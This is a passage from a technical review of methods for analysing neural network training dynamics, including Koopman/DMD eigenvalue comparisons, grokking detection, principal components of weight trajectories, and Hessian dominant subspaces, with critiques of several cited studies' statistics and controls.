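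Even then, two runs with equal eigenvalues may have different dynamics. The maps (w₁, w₂) → (0.9w₁, 0.9w₂) and (w₁, w₂) → (0.9w₁ + w₂, 0.9w₂) both have the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. Starting from (0, 1), w₁ stays at zero under the first map but rises to about 3.9 under the second before decaying. Gradient descent with momentum can behave like the second map.

The converse, that systems with the same Koopman eigenvalues are conjugate, holds near a fixed point if the linear approximation has a full set of eigenvectors, all its eigenvalues are nonzero and below 1 in magnitude, and none is a product of others. A smooth change of coordinates then turns each map into a linear one. Kvalheim and Revzen (2019) extend theorems of this kind in *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions for stable fixed points*. Outside such cases, the converse can fail. Mezić notes that von Neumann and Kolmogorov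 found non-conjugate systems with equivalent spectra, though these spectra included a continuous part. Redman and colleagues set continuous spectra aside because they expect useful training not to be chaotic.

They also say that rescaling layers leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, as reordering units does. The claim about rescaling is wrong for gradient descent. A network that computes a·w·x has the same function with a = w = 1 as with a = 10 and w = 0.1, and both versions are at a minimum of the loss (aw − 1)²/2. With a step size of 0.001, the eigenvalue for a small displacement across the line of minima is 0.998 for the first and 0.900 for the second.

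Two later methods compare more than eigenvalues. Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, also compares eigenfunctions, because matching eigenvalues don't determine how much the trajectories differ. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, search for a change of coordinates that maps one system onto the other. Their method correctly matched conjugate versions of a simple one-variable system, but they had given it a family of candidate changes that included the right one, and nobody has such a family for two neural networks.

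### The distance between two sets of eigenvalues

Estimated eigenvalues never match exactly between runs, so Redman and colleagues compare them using the Wasserstein distance. It pairs the eigenvalues of one run with those of the other so that the overall distance between paired eigenvalues is as small as possible.

This distance is an imperfect measure of differences in how long modes take to decay. Eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.999 are 0.009 apart, but their modes take 69 and 693 steps to halve. Eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.6 are 11 times further apart, although both modes halve in less than two steps.

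To judge whether the distance between two sets of eigenvalues is large, Redman and colleagues randomly swap the members of each matched pair between the sets, recompute the distance, and repeat this 100 times. They report how often the new distance is at least as large as the real one, and take a low percentage as evidence that the sets differ. But swapping the members of a pair doesn't change the gap between them, so the original pairing is still available with the same gaps. The new distance can therefore never be larger than the real one, and the percentage only measures how often the two are equal.

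The number of ties depends on how the eigenvalues are spaced. If two sets of ten eigenvalues are far apart, only about 0.2% of shuffles are ties. But if one run has eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.8 and 0.4, every shuffle is a tie, even though the slower mode takes 6.6 steps to halve in one run and 3.1 in the other. A high percentage is therefore not evidence that the runs are equivalent.

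| Comparison | Shuffles at least as far apart |
|---|---|
| Online mirror descent and online gradient descent | 25% |
| Either of these and the bisection method | 0% |
| Networks with 10 and 40 hidden units | 81% |
| Networks with 5 and 40 hidden units | 55% |
| LeNet and ResNet-20, first four windows of 100 steps | 2%, 2%, 0%, 4% |

Distances between seeds are a better baseline, because they show how much the estimates vary when only the random choices change.

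### Recovering a known equivalence

Redman and colleagues first tested the method on two optimizers known to be equivalent. Online mirror descent takes its steps in transformed coordinates, while online gradient descent here adjusts u = log x. The two produce the same motion in the limit of small steps. They ran each optimizer for 100 steps from 25 starting points on the sum of the tangents of two variables. They then fitted DMD with time delays, meaning that each snapshot combined the variables at several successive steps. The eigenvalues of the two optimizers largely overlapped and were all real and positive. The bisection method, which repeatedly halves an interval, had some complex eigenvalues.

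The check was easy to pass. With a learning rate of 0.01, a variable that starts at 0.1 only reaches about 0.09 after 100 steps. Almost any optimizer that moves this slowly and smoothly would have eigenvalues near 1, whereas bisection jumps around. A harder test would use as its control a slow, smooth optimizer that is not equivalent to the other two.

### Width and early training

The next experiment used fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units. Redman and colleagues trained 25 networks of each width on MNIST for one epoch, or 1,000 steps. For each, they also trained nine copies with initial weights changed by about 0.1%, using the same batches in the same order. They applied DMD to the weights of the last layer and kept ten modes.

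The eigenvalues for 5 and 40 units differed clearly, while those for 10 and 40 units were closer. Redman and colleagues conclude that going from 10 to 40 units improved performance mainly by adding capacity, not by changing the dynamics. No two of these networks can be strictly conjugate, because a continuous, reversible map cannot connect spaces with different numbers of dimensions. At most, they could be semi-conjugate, with the smaller system's eigenvalues forming a subset of the larger one's.

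The comparison also changed the number of time delays with the width. It used 64 delays for 5 units, 32 for 10 and 8 for 40, which kept the snapshots the same size but gave the narrow networks a much longer history. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) repeated the comparison in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* with the same number of delays at every width, using distributions of measurements instead of individual weights. They still found larger differences between widths than between seeds, which supports an effect of width, but they give no figures.

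The random seed considerably affected the eigenvalues in the original experiment. Some pairs of 40-unit networks had nearly identical eigenvalues, but the typical distance between seeds was similar to the distance between networks with 10 and 40 units. The method therefore couldn't distinguish the difference between those two widths from ordinary variation between seeds.

Redman and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, the small LeNet trained on MNIST and ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, using three seeds of each. They divided the first epoch into windows of 100 steps. In both networks, the first window had the most distinctive eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues became similar across windows after about 700 steps. ResNet-20's eigenvalues changed more between the first window and that point. This timeline agrees with earlier work based on losses and gradients.

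The two networks also had different eigenvalues, especially in the first four windows. Redman and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the networks were also trained on different datasets. Training both on the same images would separate the two explanations.

### Transformers with and without grokking

The last experiment compared two versions of a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. The version trained normally grokked, while the version with a fixed weight norm, a constraint from Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's experiments, did not. Redman and colleagues trained 20 seeds of each version and analysed the first 100 steps, before the test losses had separated much. They reduced more than 65,000 last-layer weights to ten principal components before applying DMD.

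The normal transformer had a complex pair of eigenvalues with magnitude greater than 1, meaning a growing oscillation, while the constrained transformer's pair had magnitude of about 1. The difference remained when the analysis covered 200 steps of the constrained transformer's training, by which time its training loss was closer to the normal transformer's.

Redman and colleagues suggest that eigenvalues might predict grokking. But the constraint changes the update rule from the first step and keeps the overall size of the weights from growing, so the eigenvalues of constrained and unconstrained runs would probably differ even if the difference had nothing to do with grokking. One could test the suggestion by checking whether, among runs with the same update rule, early eigenvalues predict when each run groks.

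### Eigenvalues from a short stretch of training

Equal eigenvalues don't always show that two systems are equivalent, and a single system can produce different estimates. Mezić points out that a smooth flow can be straightened into motion at constant speed around any point where it isn't at rest. Any two flows with the same number of variables are therefore conjugate over a short enough stretch, and every rate has an eigenfunction there. For example, if x increases by 1 per unit of time, eᶜˣ grows at the rate c for any c. Fixed points and repeating orbits limit the possible eigenvalues, but a run usually hasn't reached either in its first 100 steps.

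Even near a fixed point, the eigenvalues may not be isolated. Kvalheim and Revzen show that if small displacements shrink exponentially in every direction, the eigenvalue of each smooth eigenfunction is a product of eigenvalues of the linear approximation. The loss w⁴/4 doesn't meet that condition. On this loss, 1/w² grows by 2 per unit of time, so exp(−c/w²) decays at the rate 2c for any positive c. These functions are smooth even at w = 0, so every decay rate belongs to a smooth eigenfunction.

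DMD of the weight alone still returns a single number, which depends on the window. The table uses the weight at the start and end of each window, beginning from w = 1.

| Time | Weight at start | Weight at end | Factor per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.76 |
| 4–8 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.92 |
| 8–12 | 0.243 | 0.200 | 0.95 |
| 12–16 | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.97 |

The first window stands out and later ones become increasingly alike, as in the convolutional networks, even though the rule never changes. This pattern can therefore occur without any transitions, although Redman and colleagues' results could still reflect real ones.

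The eigenvalues can also depend on where an algorithm starts. Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory*, compared two equivalent algorithms applied to the function −cos x. The algorithms' eigenvalues matched for some pairs of starting points but not for others, because some starting points led to zero and others to values that kept growing.

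The choice of functions has a similar effect. In the earlier example, DMD of x gives an eigenvalue of 0.9, while DMD of log x and a constant gives only the eigenvalue 1. Noise from random batches adds uncertainty. If a mode has an eigenvalue of 0.99 and batch noise keeps it moving around its average, the standard error from 100 steps is about √((1 − 0.99²)/100) = 0.014. An estimate one standard error too low, 0.976, would imply that the mode halves in about 29 steps instead of 69, and one that is too high by the same amount, 1.004, would imply that it grows. The slightly altered copies that Redman and colleagues trained do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they used the same batches.

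### Locating grokking by the failure of the linear model

Wang, Ying and Kanamori look for grokking in the error of the linear model, not in its eigenvalues. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and recorded the log-probability of the correct answer for 100 fixed training examples. At each recording, they summarized these values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They then fitted DMD with time delays to each window of 500 steps and computed

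residual = √(Σₜ ‖ξₜ − ξ̂ₜ‖² / Σₜ ‖ξₜ‖²),

where ξₜ contains the quantiles at several successive recordings and ξ̂ₜ is the linear model's reconstruction. They interpret the eigenvalues only if the residual is low. A high residual may mean that the network is reorganizing.

The main rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. It was tested on 17 runs, five of which grokked. An alarm counted as early if it came before accuracy on new examples reached 99%.

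| Alarm threshold | Early alarms in 5 grokking runs | False alarms in 12 other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 | 3 | Not given |

The main rule did worse on another group of seeds, where it raised no alarm in any of the five grokking runs or the 11 others. Across both groups, it gave an early alarm in four of ten grokking runs and a false alarm in six of the 23 others.

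The lead times are also less useful than they appear, because they are measured to the point where accuracy reaches 99%. Most of the improvement has already happened by then, so an "early" alarm could come in the middle of it. The 95% interval for the median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. The rule also needs two windows of data, or 1,000 steps. If the lead is counted from the start of the first window, a typical alarm would come only just before accuracy reached 99%.

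The residual generally peaked after the transition. In runs with a weight decay of 1, accuracy reached 99% at about step 3,390 on average, while the residual peaked between steps 4,060 and 4,370, depending on the window length. Runs without weight decay, which didn't grok within the 6,000 steps, had the highest average peaks. This may be because the residual is a relative error. Once a network has memorized the training examples, their log-probabilities are close to zero, so small fluctuations can make the residual large.

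Wang, Ying and Kanamori also report that their alarm score ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time, with a 95% interval of 75–100%. But in a related set of 22 runs, scoring each run by its highest residual gave 41%, which is worse than chance. The total norm of the weights scored 98%. Weight decay largely determined which runs grokked and also affects the norm, so the norm's high score may partly reflect the training settings.

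The best evidence that the residual measures something real comes from experiments that perturbed the weights. Random changes of about 1% altered accuracy over the next 1,000 steps by an average of 9 percentage points in high-residual windows and 3 in low-residual ones. When Wang, Ying and Kanamori grouped the windows by weight norm, the high-norm windows were less sensitive than the low-norm ones, so the residual was not simply tracking the norm. However, halving the learning rate when the alarm went off did not reliably speed up generalization, and one of the ten runs never grokked.

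## What lies outside the leading components

Suppose a network's outputs drift by 0.5 on 1,000 inputs while a new behaviour shifts five other outputs by 1. The drift adds 1,000 × 0.5² = 250 to the squared movement and the new behaviour adds 5, about 2% of the total. A plot of the leading components could leave out the new behaviour, even if it was the most useful thing the network learned. PCA of the weights has a similar problem, because it counts a change of 0.01 equally in every weight, whether or not the change affects what the network does.

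### An ability that swings off the main axis

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, trained a transformer with 51 million weights on simple stories mixed with a memory task. In about one training sequence in ten, the model had to recall a value from the codeword paired with it. Xu tested recall at distances between codeword and value that did not appear in training. In one run, accuracy on this test swung between 0.40 and 0.78 while the language loss fell steadily. In a second run, accuracy swung between 0.20 and 0.67.

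In each of the model's eight layers, one direction accounted for 78–81% of the squared movement from the initial weights, which is no more than the 81% for a random walk measured the same way. To locate the swing in accuracy, Xu subtracted the weights at a trough from those at a neighbouring peak and compared the difference with the components. The table converts the results into shares of the difference's squared length and gives the range across layers.

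| Part of the swing | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Along the first component | 4–6% | 8–10% |
| Along components 2 to 6 | 14–21% | 54–62% |
| Outside the first six | 73–82% | 30–37% |

A six-component plot of the first run would therefore miss about three quarters of the swing. Adding a few more components would not help much, because the directions of different swings were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.08.

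The low share along the first component is weaker evidence, since it may have little to do with the memory task. Xu's values of 0.20–0.31 are similar to what a random walk produces. In a random walk of 50 steps, the difference between two positions three steps apart near the middle has a cosine of about 0.24 with the first component. A useful control would be to measure the same cosine for pairs of checkpoints equally far apart between which accuracy did not change.

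A restart experiment is more convincing. Xu resumed the first run with a fresh optimizer from its last checkpoint, where accuracy was 0.16. Accuracy rose to 0.78 within 1,000 steps, although the position along the first component hardly changed. The gain was temporary, and the second run recovered only to about 0.4.

A single direction can also hold almost all the variance in a run that learns very little. Xu's main runs used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. With plain SGD, the first component explained practically 100% of the movement between steps 600 and 2,000, compared with 62% for AdamW. But the best accuracy on the memory task was 0 with plain SGD, 0.015 with SGD with momentum, and 0.43 with AdamW.

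Weight decay probably explains the straight line, because it shrinks all the weights by the same proportion. If the weights started with GPT-2's usual standard deviation of 0.02, Xu's decay settings alone would move them about 40 units in that window without momentum and 55 with it. Xu reports distances of 40.2 and 54.2. Nearly all the movement could therefore be the random starting weights shrinking.

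### Rebuilding a network from its path

Another way to test the leading components is to rebuild the trained network from them. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, did this for 15 small transformers, each trained on addition, multiplication and x² + y² modulo 97 together. Xu computed the components of each training path, kept only the part of the final weight change that lay along the first k of them, and measured accuracy.

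Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the original accuracy on all three tasks. Reaching 99% took 3 to 16 components in most models but more than 30 in two. Most of this long tail came from the task x² + y², where accuracy levelled off at about 97% of the original and then improved slowly as Xu added components.

In these results, explained variance was a poor guide to accuracy. The first component alone explained 90–97% of the variance, yet the first two gave an accuracy of only about 40–60%. In one model, three components gave an average accuracy of 57% and five gave 94%, although three explained more than 96% of the variance. Removing just the second or just the third component made all three tasks fail.

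A single direction, the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, is enough to rebuild the trained network exactly, so the small number of components is less remarkable than it seems. Each component contains as many numbers as the network has weights, so the components do not save space, although Xu suggests they might.

Xu then simplified the change in each weight matrix separately by keeping only the largest pieces of its singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Keeping 50 pieces per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size but left accuracy at chance. Accuracy recovered only with 80 to 100 pieces. Xu therefore describes the solution as low-rank globally but full-rank locally.

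These two results don't conflict. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix grows from zero as

W(t) = t × [1 0; 0 1].

A component of a training path is a fixed pattern of changes to every weight, and that pattern can be as complicated as the network itself. For example, a rank-two weight matrix with equal singular values can move in a straight line during training, so that one component explains its whole path. Keeping only one of the matrix's two rank-one parts would still preserve just half of its squared size, and can erase one of its two outputs.

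However, the experiment doesn't show that what the network learned needs full-rank matrices. Xu truncated the change from the initial weights, which weight decay had almost completely erased by the end of training. At the strongest setting, 25,000 steps would shrink them to less than a billionth of their original size. The change therefore includes the removal of a random matrix, which has full rank whatever the network learned, and truncating the change puts part of that matrix back.

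The measured sizes of the pieces fit this explanation. Capturing 90% of a change took about half of the pieces and capturing 99% took 77–80%, close to the 51% and 77% for a large square matrix of random numbers. Truncating the final matrices directly would be a better test.

### One subspace for the output matrix

The growing 2 × 2 matrix also helps interpret a result about real language models. A model's output matrix, or readout, has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The logit for a token is the dot product of its row with the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers that the final layer produces. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) pooled the rows from many Pythia checkpoints and looked for a single subspace that fits all of them.

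| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each row | 768 | 2,048 |
| Variance explained by one 256-dimensional subspace | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Same, if variance were equal in every direction | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Variance explained by a sparse dictionary | 0.92 | 0.86 |

A sparse dictionary reconstructs each row from a small subset of its learned directions, called features. This one had 24,576 features and used 1–2% of them for a typical row. Unlike the fixed subspace, a feature could also change direction between checkpoints.

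He and colleagues caution that the two methods did not have equal budgets. The dictionary's was much larger. For Pythia-160M, the dictionary has 1.21 billion parameters, nearly as many as the 1.24 billion numbers in the 32 matrices it describes, so its better fit doesn't make it a more compact summary. The low figures for the subspace show that the rows don't stay within a few fixed directions. They are not evidence against a low-dimensional training path, since 32 checkpoints, each treated as one point, always fit into 31 dimensions.

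A good fit to the output matrix doesn't guarantee good predictions. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, replacing the output matrix with the dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's top prediction 30% of the time. A narrower dictionary for Pythia-160M explained 78% of the variance but raised the loss by 3.76 per token.

Conversely, a whole ability can depend on a few features. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". He et al. decoded hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B with the dictionary's version of the final output matrix, which chose the right verb form 90% of the time. Removing eight of the features lowered accuracy to 49%, about chance, whereas removing eight comparable random features gave 93%.

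Some of what a network has learned does not appear in its outputs at all, so it is also missing from essential dynamics. By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model still chose between singular and plural verbs at chance. To test whether the output matrix causes such delays, He and colleagues trained small models in which that matrix learned at different speeds. When it learned faster, a similar gap closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

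### Ranking directions by their effects

If movement is a poor measure of importance, one can rank directions by how much they change the outputs. Take a network with two weights and the output

f = 10w₁ + 0.1w₂.

Suppose w₁ moves by 0.1 and changes the output by 1, while w₂ moves by 1 and changes the output by 0.1. Then w₂ accounts for 99% of the squared movement but only 1% of the squared effects on the output.

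Honarvar does this for the modes of a network's weight updates. The modes uₖ are perpendicular to one another, and if vₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ is the update at checkpoint t, the contribution of mode k is

gₖₜ(x) = (uₖ · vₜ) × J(x, wₜ)uₖ,

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs on input x with respect to the weights. The first factor is how far the weights moved along the mode, and the second is how much a unit of that movement changes the outputs. Adding up the contributions over the run gives each mode's total effect.

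Honarvar applied this to 51 checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which gave 50 modes, then ranked the modes on 128 texts and tested them on 128 others. The table compares two ways of choosing which modes to keep. R² measures how well the kept modes reproduce the change in all the logits since initialization, and agreement measures how often they give the same top prediction as the trained model.

| Modes kept | R², ranked by effect | R², ranked by movement | Agreement, by effect | Agreement, by movement |
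|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 77% | 77% |

Five modes chosen by effect reproduce the logits far better than five chosen by movement, but neither set recovers the model's top predictions, even with an R² of 0.97. R² measures fit across all 50,304 logits, whereas the top prediction depends only on which logit is highest, so a small error spread over many logits can change the prediction even when R² is high. The importance of an effect therefore depends on the measure used.

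The 77% agreement for all 50 modes reflects numerical error in the calculation, and a finer calculation with the complete updates reached 98%. With twice as many checkpoints, 80 of 100 modes gave 64% agreement, compared with 97% for the complete updates. The 20 omitted modes had the least overall effect on the logits, but they determined about a third of the predictions.

Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the modes with the largest effects on the outputs. Small transformers learned to continue repeated sequences, the task of an induction head. Honarvar then restarted each run from the same initial weights and removed the part of every gradient that lay along one, three or five of those modes. By step 7,000, accuracy on new sequences was 22–39%, compared with 96% in the original runs. Accuracy was 86–89% when Honarvar instead removed the same number of modes that had moved about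 as much but had less effect on the outputs.

This is the most direct evidence that a mode's movement and its importance differ, because the modes compared moved by similar amounts. But blocking five modes did less damage than blocking one. Training also stopped at step 10,000, so the blocked networks might have learned the task later in another way. Honarvar also had to finish a run before knowing which modes to block.

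### Steep directions are not the path's directions

The related claim that training happens in a tiny subspace refers to a different subspace. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction at the current weights. For a classifier with k classes, about k of its eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors span the dominant subspace. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly within this subspace and suggested that learning might happen there too.

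In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained three small classifiers with SGD until the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace, then removed one part of each update. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part in the dominant subspace, but training worked as well as before when they removed that part, even though it made up most of every update. One of the networks had reached only 53% accuracy when they began doing this, so the result was not just an effect of late training.

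Their two-weight example explains the result. The loss is

L(x, y) = (1000x² + y²)/2,

so x is the steep direction. With a learning rate of 0.0001, x shrinks by 10% per step, while y takes about 6,900 steps to halve. The noise of small batches keeps knocking x slightly off zero. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly along x, although nearly all the remaining progress is along y. After the first few dozen steps, PCA of the path would put y first, and the Hessian would still put x first.

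In larger networks, too, the gradient's alignment with the directions of strongest curvature seems to come from noise. The alignment disappeared when Song and colleagues switched from minibatch to full-dataset gradients, although training followed a similar path. In Xu's language model, the main direction of the path was also nearly perpendicular to the directions of strongest curvature.

The steep directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (Zakarin and Singh, 2025) reproduced Song and colleagues' result from most starting points in a run, but found that training without the dominant part often diverged at larger learning rates because the curvature kept growing. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that the dominant subspace explains how curvature changes rather than where the loss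 falls.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) prove in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* that the path and the steepest directions align with the same small subspace in two idealized tasks. Researchers have to measure whether this also happens in a given network.

### What a coarse summary can get right

A summary can describe the large-scale order of training without containing every mechanism. In Honarvar's Pythia-70M analysis, the rankings by movement and by effect had a correlation of 0.88, so modes that moved more usually had larger effects. Xu's modular arithmetic models failed if any one of the first three components was missing, although those components did not contain everything the models had learned.

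Coarse summaries can also show roughly when the main reorganization happens. He et al. tracked the ten leading directions of the output matrix from checkpoint to checkpoint. These directions hold only a small part of the variance late in training, but they rotated most just before step 256 or 512, depending on the model. With the sparse dictionaries, which have over a billion parameters each, the main reorganization appeared between steps 512 and 1,600. The simpler method is good enough to tell whether the output matrix changes early or late.

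Carroll and colleagues' plot of transient ridge is another example. Its two components accounted for only 27.5% of the variance, but finding more mechanisms in the other 72.5% would not reverse the order of events.

The defence doesn't cover what a summary leaves out. A smooth path is no evidence that a network learned nothing new, and an unchanged HMM state shows only that the chosen metrics stayed similar. An analyst interested in a particular ability should measure it at every checkpoint, then calculate how much of the associated change lies in the plotted components. If the share is as low as the 4–6% in Xu's first run, the plot cannot show when the ability appeared or disappeared.
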